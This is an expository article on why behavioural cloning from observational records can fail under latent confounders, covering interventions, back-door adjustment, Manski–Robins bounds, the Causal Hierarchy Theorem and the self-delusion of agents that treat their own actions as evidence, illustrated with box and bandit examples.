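# Why watching other agents act may not teach an agent to decide: the causal insufficiency of observational data

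## The difference between watching an action and taking it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from records of what another agent did. Recordings of human drivers can train a self-driving car, and recordings of a person guiding a robot arm can train the arm to move on its own. Engineers favour this approach when learning by trial and error would need a reward (a numerical score for success) that is hard to write down. The recorded agent is the demonstrator, which many papers call the "expert". The agent that learns from the records and then acts is the imitator.

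Demonstrators often act on information that the records omit. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of drones filming motorway traffic from above. The footage captures the cars' speeds and positions, but not the tail light that a driver watches on the car in front. An agent can learn from such records which outcomes accompanied which actions, but it may not be able to learn what would happen if it took the same actions without seeing the tail light, and a longer recording would not help.

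The imitator learns a policy, a rule π that gives the probability of each action from what the agent has observed. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as the attempt to approximate the demonstrator's policy from data about its behaviour, and counts behavioural cloning as the foundational method. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded observations. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), training adjusts the policy until its actions differ as little as possible, on average, from those in the records. The method assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally and that the recorded situation is enough to infer the right action, but the second assumption fails if the records leave out the tail light.

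### Seeing and setting

A latent variable is a quantity that influences events but is absent from the records. Reasoning about latent variables requires a description of how events come about, usually a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable, that determine the variable's value from its causes and from chance. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the model as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. V stands for the variables inside the model, U for outside factors whose causes are not modeled, F for the equations, and P(U) for the probabilities of the outside factors, which supply all the randomness. A causal graph shows only the outline of the model, with a node for each variable in V and an arrow from each cause to its effect.

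*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the use of a graph with the example of a lawn sprinkler. The season affects how long the sprinkler runs and how much rain falls, and both the sprinkler and the rain make the pavement slippery. Suppose a farmer looks up the days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes. Those days cluster in certain seasons, so their rainfall reflects those seasons. The slipperiness on those days follows the conditional distribution P(s | d), where d is the sprinkler time and s is the slipperiness.

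Now suppose the farmer sets the sprinkler to ten minutes by hand, whatever the season. This is an intervention, written do(d). It replaces the equation for the sprinkler time with a constant, which deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler, and leaves every other equation unchanged. The slipperiness now follows P(s | do(d)), which describes all days, not only those on which the sprinkler would have run for ten minutes anyway.

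The season is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. If the farmer has recorded it, a formula known as back-door adjustment removes its influence. With t for the season,

P(s | do(d)) = Σ_t P(s | d, t) P(t)

The farmer finds how slippery the pavement was on ten-minute days within each season, then averages over the seasons, weighting each by its share of all days, P(t). Plain conditioning differs only in weighting each season by its share of ten-minute days, P(t | d). The farmer's method is called back-door adjustment because, in the graph, a route between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action is called a back-door path. The adjustment is valid when the variables in the sum block every such path and are not effects of the action.

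A latent confounder rules out this remedy and can reverse the ranking of two actions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, whose computer records treatments and recoveries but not patients' ages. The physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Treatment 0 would cure the youngest 40 per cent of all patients, and treatment 1 would cure a smaller group, say the youngest 20 per cent. The records therefore show a recovery rate of zero for treatment 0, which went only to patients it could not cure, and 25 per cent for treatment 1. An agent that relies on these rates would choose treatment 1, even though giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40 per cent of patients and giving everyone treatment 1 would cure only 20 per cent.

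### The two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the smallest example of the gap. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. Let Θ be the box with the prize, A the box that someone opens, and O what that box holds. The demonstrator learns Θ before choosing and always opens the box with the prize, so P(A = a | Θ = θ) is 1 when a = θ and 0 otherwise. The records list A and O but not Θ.

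A reader of these records finds that the demonstrator opened each box about half the time and won the prize every time. The choice also gives the hidden fact away. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize was in box a, given that the demonstrator opened box a, is

P(Θ = a | a) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

It follows that P(prize | a) = 1 for either box. As a prediction about the demonstrator this is correct.

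An imitator then takes the demonstrator's place without learning Θ. Its choice cannot depend on where the prize is, so the choice carries no information about where the prize is, and P(Θ = a | do(a)) remains 1/2. Back-door adjustment over Θ gives

P(prize | do(a)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The first term covers the case in which the prize is in the opened box and the second the case in which it is in the other. Written out in full, with an imitator that picks a box by tossing a coin, the two situations look like this:

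| Prize in | Box opened | Found | Probability when the demonstrator chooses | Probability when the imitator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | prize | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 2 | frog | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | frog | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2 | prize | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The imitator opens each box as often as the demonstrator does, but its choices don't depend on where the prize is. All of the demonstrator's success came from that dependence.

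The zero in the adjustment comes from the rules of the game. This demonstrator never opens the wrong box, so no record would contain a frog, even if it listed Θ. The gap between P(prize | a) and P(prize | do(a)) does not depend on the demonstrator being flawless; Ortega and colleagues point out that the argument also holds when choices and outcomes are partly random. If the demonstrator opens the wrong box in one round out of ten, P(prize | a) falls to 0.9, while P(prize | do(a)) is still 1/2. Records that listed Θ would then include some frogs, and a reader could compute the adjustment from them.

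If the imitator does see Θ before it chooses, observing an action and taking it give the same prediction, P(O | Θ, A) = P(O | Θ, do(A)), and an imitator that copies the demonstrator wins every time. Much the same happens when the imitator's other observations are rich enough to reveal Θ indirectly, which Ortega and colleagues think is often the case in practice.

The calculation also requires knowing that the arrow runs from Θ to A. If the choice of box instead determined where the prize went, the records would look the same, but opening either box would win.

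An imitator that treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is will be certain that whichever box it picked contains a prize. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, and it grows more serious when the agent makes many decisions in a row.

### Three questions to keep apart

In everyday speech, "learning from an expert" covers three questions: what the demonstrator will do next, what would happen if the imitator took a particular action, and whether the imitator can match the demonstrator's results. Much of the confusion about imitation comes from answering one of these questions and assuming that the others are settled.

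Predicting the demonstrator's next action is an ordinary statistical problem. It requires P(a | past observations and actions), which can be estimated from enough records as long as the demonstrator keeps behaving as before. The reader of those records does not need to know what the demonstrator knows. In the box game, the best forecast gives each box a probability of one half, and once the demonstrator has opened one, the reader can predict the prize with certainty.

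The effect of an action is P(o | do(a)). It is identifiable if unlimited records, combined with the stated assumptions, allow only one answer. In the box game, records of A and O alone do not identify it, and we got the value of 1/2 by knowing the rules.

Zhang and colleagues call a demonstrator's performance imitable when some policy π, computable from the records, satisfies P(y | do(π)) = P(y) in every model that fits the causal graph. Here y is the outcome that matters, so the equation means that the policy does as well as the demonstrator did. No policy can do this in the box game. An imitator that opens box 1 with probability q wins with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is, while the demonstrator always wins.

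A learner can answer the question about prediction perfectly and still fail to match the driver, as Zhang and colleagues show with a simplified version of the motorway example. Every variable is 0 or 1. Z stands for the speeds and positions that the drone films, and U is an unseen influence. Z and U are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The tail light L is 1 when exactly one of Z and U is 1. The driver's action X is 1 when Z and L are equal and 0 when they differ. The reward is 1 when an odd number of X, Z and L are 1, so the driver always earns a reward of 1.

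In the footage, X is 0 or 1 equally often, whatever the value of Z. A clone that reproduces P(x | z) exactly will therefore choose between the two at random with equal probability, and its expected reward is 0.5. Better training cannot help, since the clone already predicts the driver as well as anyone can from the footage.

An imitator may also be able to identify the effects of its policies but not match the demonstrator, or match the demonstrator without being able to identify those effects. Zhang and colleagues give a causal graph in which the action affects the outcome through a recorded intermediate step, while a latent variable influences both the action and the outcome. The effect of every policy is identifiable for that graph. But in one model that fits it, the demonstrator always succeeds and every policy open to the imitator succeeds half the time, so the imitator can learn exactly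 how well it will do and still cannot match the demonstrator. In another of their graphs, the action leads to the outcome along a simple chain with no common cause, but nobody recorded the outcome. The effects are then impossible to compute, yet an imitator that takes each action as often as the demonstrator did will obtain the same distribution of outcomes.

### Causally sufficient records, and where the idea comes from

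Records are causally sufficient when they include every common cause of any two recorded variables (*Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*, 2024). In the box game, {A, O} is not sufficient because it omits Θ, a common cause of A and O, and adding Θ makes it sufficient. The records can omit other causes, such as a gust of wind that affects the outcome but not the demonstrator's choice.

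*Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) credits the assumption of causal sufficiency to Spirtes and colleagues (2000) and illustrates it with the simplest case. If two variables are statistically dependent and causally sufficient, one of them must cause the other. Without the assumption, it is also possible that neither causes the other and something unseen causes both.

Sufficiency depends on what the observer can see. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a physician with a patient's genetic data and one without it observe different parts of the same situation. Standard imitation learning assumes that the demonstrator and the imitator observe the same things. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) argue in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* that this is rarely true of real systems, because demonstrators often have extra sensors or context and latent conditions such as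 wind, friction and payload vary.

The formal idea of an intervention is older than machine learning. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to work in econometrics by Haavelmo in 1943 and by Strotz and Wold in 1960. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl turned it into a general method based on graphs, introducing the back-door criterion in 1993 and the do notation in 1995.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, which from lowest to highest are seeing, doing, and imagining how things would have gone otherwise. A shop that considers doubling a price faces a question about doing. Its sales records may include earlier price rises, but those happened under particular market conditions, and customers may respond differently this time. Pearl holds that passive observation alone cannot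 settle such a question "regardless of how big the data", though his own methods derive effects from passive records once somebody adds a causal graph. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the same scheme and places supervised learning, which includes behavioural cloning, at the level of seeing.

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, then at the University of Cambridge, applied the distinction to an agent's own behaviour. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008), they imagine a statistician who fits a model to a data point and then draws a simulated point from the model. She would never treat the simulated point as new evidence, because it reflects only the assumptions already in the model. She then hears that the source of the data will respond to her simulated point. She can learn from the response, but still not from her own point. An agent's actions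 are like the simulated point, and in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), Ortega and Braun conclude that it makes no sense for an agent to draw inferences from its own actions.

Research on imitators that see less than their demonstrators followed about a decade later. In a paper that first appeared in 2020, Zhang and colleagues asked when an imitator can still copy successfully from records made under a latent confounder. Ortega and colleagues applied the older argument about an agent's own actions to large sequence models, including language models, and treated self-delusion as a separate problem from confounding in the records. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the work that came next. That work began with demonstrators who know a hidden context that stays fixed throughout an episode, then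 turned to hidden variables that change over time and that even the demonstrator only partly knows.

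## Why the same records fit different effects

Anyone who knows the rules of the box game can compute the effect of opening a box. An imitator usually has only records, and different rules can produce the same records.

### One set of records, two models

Suppose a demonstrator has handled a very large number of cases, taking action 1 in half of them and action 0 in the other half. Action 1 succeeded in 80 per cent of its cases and action 0 in 40 per cent. Let A be the action and let Y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The records then contain four kinds of entry:

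| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Action 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In the coin-toss model, the demonstrator tosses a fair coin to choose the action. The probability of success is 0.8 after action 1 and 0.4 after action 0. Nothing influences both the action and the outcome, so P(Y = 1 | do(1)) is 0.8 and P(Y = 1 | do(0)) is 0.4.

In the hidden-difficulty model, half of the cases are easy and half are hard. The demonstrator can see which is which, takes action 1 in every easy case and takes action 0 in every hard one. The records omit the difficulty. The chances of success are as follows:

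| | Action 1 | Action 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 0.8 | 1 |
| Hard case | 0 | 0.4 |

Only the 0.8 and the 0.4 leave any trace in the records, because the demonstrator never tries the other two combinations. An agent that sets the action without seeing the difficulty meets easy and hard cases equally often, so

P(Y = 1 | do(1)) = 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.4

P(Y = 1 | do(0)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.7

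The two models give every possible entry the same probability, so no statistical test on the records can distinguish them. But action 1 is the better choice in the coin-toss model and the worse choice in the hidden-difficulty model.

The demonstrator in this example chooses badly, since action 0 would have worked better even in the easy cases. But a competent demonstrator could leave the same records. If the success rate of action 0 in easy cases were 0.7 instead of 1, the records would not change, but the demonstrator would be picking the better action every time. P(Y = 1 | do(0)) would then be 0.55, still higher than the 0.4 for action 1. Assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally is therefore not enough to determine which action is better for an agent that cannot see the difficulty.

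Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, construct a similar reversal in which patients choose between a human physician and an AI physician. Of those who choose the AI, 90 per cent are alive a year later, against 80 per cent of those who choose the human. In the model, about 89 per cent would be alive if everyone were sent to the AI, and about 94 per cent if everyone were sent to the human. Almost 7 per cent of all patients choose the AI and die but would have lived under the human, compared with only 2.5 per cent who choose the human and die but would have lived under the AI.

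A treatment can also have an effect that doesn't show in the records at all. In another example, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so treatment and recovery are statistically independent. These records fit a model in which the treatment has no effect, but they also fit one in which treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

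### How far the records narrow the answer

The records still exclude some answers. Let Y_a be the outcome that a case would have if someone set the action to a, and divide the cases according to what the demonstrator did:

P(y | do(a)) = P(Y_a = y, A = a) + P(Y_a = y, A ≠ a)

Where the demonstrator took action a anyway, setting the action to a changes nothing. The first term is therefore P(y, a), which the records supply. The second term covers the cases in which the demonstrator did something else, and nobody saw what action a would have done there. Outcome y might have followed in none of those cases or in all of them, so the term lies between 0 and 1 − P(a). It follows that

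P(y, a) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(y, a) + 1 − P(a)

The econometrician Charles Manski and the epidemiologist James Robins derived these natural bounds independently around 1990. In the example, the bounds on the success rate are 0.4 and 0.9 for do(1), and 0.2 and 0.7 for do(0). In the hidden-difficulty model, one success rate equals its lower bound and the other equals its upper bound.

With two actions and an outcome that is either success or failure, the bounds can never prove that one action is better. The advantage of do(1) over do(0) can be as low as −P(Y = 0, A = 1) − P(Y = 1, A = 0) and as high as P(Y = 1, A = 1) + P(Y = 0, A = 0), so the range always includes zero. Here it runs from −0.3 to 0.7.

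More data does not shrink this range. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes partly from having too few cases, from causal unidentifiability, which would remain even with infinitely many. For example, a drug might raise the weight of patients who have a certain enzyme and have no effect on anyone else. If doctors prescribe it only to patients with the enzyme, and the records omit the laboratory results, the drug appears to raise everyone's weight. Adding more patients treated in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

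More records also make the estimates of the ends of the interval for do(1) more precise without bringing the ends closer together. With 100 records, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.10 for the lower end and 0.06 for the upper end. With a million records, both margins are about 0.001 or less, but the ends are still 0.5 apart. If an agent had to name a single figure, the midpoint, 0.65, would have the smallest worst-case error, but it could still be wrong by 0.25 however long the demonstrator had been recorded.

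Assumptions can narrow the intervals. If the demonstrator always picks the better action for the case at hand, no fixed action can beat the demonstrator's own success rate of 0.6. The intervals then become 0.4 to 0.6 for do(1) and 0.2 to 0.6 for do(0), which still overlap. Sensitivity analysis instead assumes a limit on the strength of the confounding. Suppose each action's success rate in the cases where the demonstrator avoided it is within 0.2 of its recorded rate. Then do(1) succeeds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 and do(0) with one between 0.3 and 0.5, so action 1 is better. The ranking holds for any limit below 0.4. But the records cannot be used to check whether the limit itself is correct. Taufiq raises the same objection to established methods that restrict how far a confounder can influence the choice of action.

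### Sequences of actions

The intervals usually widen when an agent has to act many times. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) prove a version of the standard result for records of whole sequences of actions, such as the treatments a patient receives in intensive care. Even infinitely many records do not identify the effect of a particular sequence unless the demonstrators always follow it. In that case, their choices cannot depend on anything hidden, and the records show the effect directly.

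For an outcome that is either success or failure, the width of the natural bounds is one minus the probability that the demonstrator followed the entire sequence. A demonstrator who follows the sequence with probability 0.9 at each step completes ten steps with probability 0.35, so the interval is 0.65 wide. If the probability at each step is one half, the interval is 0.999 wide and excludes almost nothing. Calculating the bounds for a numerical outcome such as heart rate requires known limits on the outcome, because the lowest and highest possible values stand in for the unseen ones.

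Cornish and colleagues obtain narrower intervals by asking only about patients whose condition develops in a certain way during treatment. Doctors may often follow a treatment sequence in such patients even if they rarely follow it overall. They also prove that these bounds are as tight as possible without further assumptions, because for each end of the interval, some model fits the records exactly and reaches that end.

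Their purpose is to check digital twins, computer simulations that predict how a real process will respond to interventions. Records alone cannot prove that a simulation is correct, so the check is whether any of its predictions fall outside the bounds. Such a prediction must be wrong whatever the confounder is. In the two-action example, a simulation that gave do(1) a success rate of 0.3 would fail this check, while one that gave 0.5 would pass but might still be wrong. The bounds can also shorten an agent's later experiments by ruling out some actions in advance.

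### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The two-action example is typical of causal models. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove this in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which concerns Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining.

The theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, the levels of seeing, doing and imagining do not collapse. Doing collapses to seeing if every model that matches the true model's probabilities for passive observations also matches its probabilities for every intervention. If it did collapse, an agent could read the correct effects from any model that fitted the records. Imagining collapses to doing if every model that matches the true model on every intervention also matches it on every question about what would have happened otherwise.

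"Almost all" here means that if a model is drawn at random from any distribution that spreads its probability smoothly over the possible models, the probability of drawing one with a collapse is zero. Such models do exist. In one of them, a fair coin determines X, and Y always copies X. Observation and experiment together are then enough to answer every question about what would have happened otherwise.

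All the exceptions concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Observational probabilities never determine all the effects of interventions, because for every model there is another with the same observational probabilities and different effects.

If some variable in the true model influences another, the proof replaces all the influences with a single latent variable that determines every variable at once. In the two-action example, this latent variable would draw a complete entry, such as "action 1, success", with the probability in the table. The records would look the same, but the action would have no influence on the outcome, so do(1) and do(0) would both succeed at the overall rate of 0.6. If no variable in the true model influences another, the proof adds an influence that does not show in the records, like the effect of the treatment that raised recovery to three quarters.

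Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. The theorem means that observation alone leaves at least one effect undetermined, but a particular effect may still be identifiable once somebody assumes a causal graph. They describe a chain of three variables, X, Z and Y, in which each variable copies the one before it with occasional errors. Suppose each copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The records are the same whether the chain runs from X to Y or from Y to X. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82 if the chain starts at X, but if it starts at Y, setting X has no effect on Y and the probability stays at one half. Someone who knows which way the chain runs, perhaps because X always happens first, can compute the effect exactly.

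Even with an assumed causal graph, the records do not always determine an action's effect. In another of the paper's examples, the action influences the outcome and a latent variable influences both. Two models share this graph and produce the same records, but the success rate under do(1) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

### A version about what tests can verify

Some statisticians object to calling a set of models negligible on the grounds that it has probability zero, since this seems to depend on the choice of probability measure. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a version of the theorem that instead uses topology, which describes mathematically which models lie close to one another. It confirms that observation never determines all the effects of interventions. It also shows that experiments settle every question about what would have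 happened otherwise only in a meager set of cases, meaning one that is negligible in the topological sense.

A meager set is a countable union of sets with gaps everywhere, meaning that every region, however small, contains a smaller region that the set misses completely. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of tests meets two requirements. When the hypothesis is true, the probability of accepting it approaches one as the data grow. When it is false, that probability stays below a fixed limit at every sample size. The verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets, which are sets that contain a region around each of their members. A meager set contains no nonempty open set, so no amount of experimental data could verify an assumption strong enough to justify every inference about what would have happened otherwise.

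The coin-toss and hidden-difficulty models generate records with the same distribution, so any test on the records would return "no confounder" equally often under both. An agent that has only these records therefore cannot tell whether a confounder is present.

More powerful learning methods face the same limit. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) explains that if models with the same observational probabilities have different effects, no function that receives only those probabilities can return the right effect in every case. A neural network trained on the records is such a function, however large it is. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the missing information as the number of additional bits needed to specify the answers at a higher level once the answers at a lower level are known.

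### When observing an action is the same as setting it

The hidden-difficulty model misleads an agent because the difficulty influences the demonstrator's choice and is missing from the records. If the records include every cause of the action, this problem disappears. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, state the condition as a lemma. Let z be the recorded circumstances. If z includes all the direct causes of the action, then

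P(y | z, a) = P(y | z, do(a))

In a model that lists every common cause, recorded or not, the probability of a complete set of values is a product with one factor per variable, the probability of that variable's value given its direct causes. The factor for the action is P(a | c), where c stands for the values of the action's direct causes. The intervention do(a) removes this factor and leaves the others unchanged.

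Now fix z and a, and add up the probabilities over all the variables that remain. Since z includes c, the factor P(a | c) is the same in every term of the sum and can be moved outside it:

P(y, z, a) = P(a | c) × P(y, z | do(a))

P(z, a) = P(a | c) × P(z | do(a))

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(a | c) and gives the lemma. If one of the causes were latent, this factor would vary from term to term, so it could not be moved outside the sum.

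The records can omit influences that affect only the action. Cornish and colleagues describe the condition as a demonstrator choosing from recorded information, plus randomness unrelated to the process, such as a coin toss. The records can even omit an important cause of the outcome, as another medical example from Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues shows. A drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Physicians usually prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. About 74 per cent of patients who take the drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who do not. But only 25 per cent would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did.

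Records that include blood pressure are enough to discover this, even if nobody ever measures resistance, because blood pressure is the only cause of the prescription apart from chance. Among patients who take the drug, all of those with the symptom survive, along with about 1.6 per cent of those without it. The symptom affects 23.75 per cent of all patients, so back-door adjustment gives

P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 ≈ 0.25

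The condition holds by design in a randomised trial, where a chance procedure assigns the treatment. Schulte and Poupart also give the example of Go, a board game with no hidden information. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, first trained on records of games between masters, and it had access to all the board information the masters had. But the records do not show how strong each player was. A stronger player may choose different moves and also play the rest of the game better, so it is easier to learn from such records how a move affects the next position than how it affects who wins. For less orderly processes, Cornish and colleagues report wide agreement that typical records rarely meet the condition.

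The lemma also requires that the demonstrator sometimes takes action a in circumstances z. Otherwise P(y | z, a) is undefined, as in the box game, where the demonstrator never opens the wrong box. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows that combinations missing from the data can leave effects undetermined even without a latent confounder. If two models fit the data but disagree about a certain fraction of the possible interventions, any answers a learner gives will be wrong for at least half of that fraction under at least one of the models. More data of the same kind will not reduce this error if the missing combinations never occur.

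An experiment with image classifiers illustrates the problem. Each image contained three handwritten digits, and the colour of the ink varied with the size of the digit, so a network could learn to read either the shape or the colour. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. The researchers then edited single digits so that shape and colour no longer matched. On these images, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels in 26 per cent of cases, and the colour-based labels disagreed with the shape-based labels equally often.

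### When the records omit the reward

The records in all these examples include the outcome, but imitators often lack even that. In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues describe imitation learning as learning a policy from observational data without complete knowledge of the reward function. For example, footage of motorway traffic shows how the cars moved but includes no score for the driving.

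If the records omit Y, then P(y, a) could be anything from 0 to P(a), and the natural bounds run from 0 to 1. Recording every cause of the action does not help, because the lemma then equates two unknown quantities. For example, if a demonstrator chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, there is no confounder, but the reward might be 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0, or the other way round. The recorded actions would be the same in both cases, so an agent could not tell which action always succeeds.

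Sometimes a designer can use a formula to calculate the missing rewards from the records, as when the reward depends only on a car's speed and its distance from other cars. In the simplified motorway example, however, the reward depends on the tail light. Someone who knew the formula, but not how the driver responded to the light, could not calculate the reward from the footage.

The demonstrator's choices are then the main evidence about the reward. Copying them can still succeed in some cases, but whether it does is a separate question from whether the effects are identifiable. A perfectly competent demonstrator's most frequent action may not be the best one for an agent that sees less. Suppose that in 90 per cent of cases, action 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 and action 0 with probability 0.79, so the demonstrator takes action 1. In the other 10 per cent, action 1 always fails and action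 0 always succeeds, so the demonstrator takes action 0. An agent that cannot tell the two kinds of case apart would succeed 72 per cent of the time by always taking action 1, and 81 per cent of the time by always taking action 0.

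## How an agent that follows its own predictions misreads its actions

An imitator that acts more than once sees the results of its own actions, which the demonstrator's records don't include. In the box game, an imitator that opens box 1 and finds a frog can work out that the prize is in box 2. If the prize stays there, the imitator can win every later round. Whether it does depends on how it interprets its own past actions.

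A common design treats an agent's own history of actions and observations as if the demonstrator had produced it. Engineers train a model to predict the next entry in records that alternate between the demonstrator's actions and the observations that followed. To act, the agent samples an action from the model's prediction, observes the result, adds both to its history and samples again. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes how this could mislead a self-driving car. Human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice even where they cannot see it. A car that learns from their driving but does not receive the forecast could infer from its own high speed that there is no ice on the road.

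### Two posteriors that differ by one factor

Let θ be a latent variable that the demonstrator knows and that stays fixed throughout, such as whether the road is icy. Assume that the agent has a perfect model, with the correct prior probability P(θ), the demonstrator's behaviour P(a | θ) and the probability of each result P(o | θ, a). After one action a and one observation o, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the updated probability of θ:

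P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

This is correct if the demonstrator took the action. If the agent took it without knowing θ, the correct posterior is

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

Ortega and colleagues compare these formulas to show where the delusion comes from. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the demonstrator would take action a if the hidden fact were θ. When the demonstrator acts, this factor belongs in the formula because the choice reveals what the demonstrator knew. An agent that does not know θ chooses a with the same probability whatever θ is, so this factor is the same in every term and cancels.

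In a longer history, if the agent treats its actions as evidence, every past action adds another factor P(a | θ) to the posterior. The correct posterior contains only the factors for the observations, so the agent can learn from what its actions led to, but not from having taken them.

Vuorio and colleagues define two policies that choose the next action by averaging the demonstrator's behaviour over the possible values of θ, weighted by posterior probability. The conditional policy uses the posterior P(θ | a, o), and the interventional policy uses P(θ | do(a), o). If training succeeds completely, behavioural cloning with access to the history produces the conditional policy, because that policy is the best possible predictor of the demonstrator.

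### The five-armed bandit

Ortega and colleagues compare the two policies on a multi-armed bandit, a slot machine whose arms pay out at different rates. Their machine has five arms, each equally likely to be the best. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The demonstrator knows which arm is best, but pulls it with probability only 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator knows all these numbers but not which arm is best.

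Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Under the conditional policy, the weight for "arm 3 is best" is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight for each of the other four arms is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that arm 3 is best is 0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075), or one third. The interventional policy leaves out the factors 0.6 and 0.1, so the probability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 8 per cent.

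| | Probability that arm 3 is best | Probability for each other arm | Chance of pulling arm 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After a failure, conditional policy | 33% | 17% | 27% |
| After a failure, interventional policy | 8% | 23% | 14% |

After seeing arm 3 fail, the conditional agent is more confident that it is the best arm. The agent treats its own choice as evidence, which multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while the failure divides them by 3. The odds therefore double with every failed pull, and a successful pull multiplies them by 18. If arm 3 fails three times in a row, the conditional agent gives it a two-thirds probability of being the best arm, although the correct probability is below 1 per cent.

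A mistaken belief of this kind can sustain itself. Suppose the conditional agent has become almost certain that a wrong arm is the best one. It then pulls that arm in 60 per cent of rounds and the best arm in 10 per cent. It wins 30 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for an agent that chooses arms at random and 55 per cent for the demonstrator. Even so, the odds it assigns to the wrong arm against the best one grow by a factor of about 1.7 in a typical round. If it interpreted the same pulls correctly, those odds would shrink by about a third each round.

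Ortega and colleagues published three runs of each policy, each lasting twenty rounds. They labelled the best arm as arm 1.

| Policy | Arms pulled, in order | Pulls of arm 1 in the last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 0 |
| Conditional | 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 5 |
| Conditional | 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 0 |
| Interventional | 14431 11531 11411 11111 | 5 |
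| Interventional | 54534 53323 11155 11111 | 5 |
| Interventional | 21115 45414 51111 14111 | 4 |

In the first run, the conditional agent pulled arm 3 nineteen times, although fourteen of those pulls failed. In the second run, the conditional agent settled on the right arm. The interventional agents tried more arms early on, and all three ended up pulling mostly arm 1.

Three runs of each policy can only illustrate the difference. Ortega and colleagues calculated the probabilities from the known rules, and Vuorio and colleagues tested whether a trained network behaves the same way. They trained a recurrent neural network, which remembers past events, to clone the demonstrator in episodes of 100 rounds. They generated new demonstrations for every training step, so a shortage of data could not explain any failure, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The network's choices closely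 matched those of the conditional policy, both on the demonstrator's histories and when the network acted for itself. In the second case, it did much worse than the demonstrator.

### Thompson sampling

An agent can follow the interventional policy without computing an average. It draws one value of θ at random from its current posterior, acts as the demonstrator would if that value were true, and updates the posterior when it sees the result. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is Thompson sampling, a method for bandit problems that William Thompson published in 1933. The method makes the agent explore, because while it is unsure which arm is best, it will try different arms in different rounds.

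In the usual version of Thompson sampling, the imagined demonstrator always takes the best action, so the agent eventually does too. In the five-armed bandit, the interventional agent approaches the demonstrator's actual behaviour and pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time.

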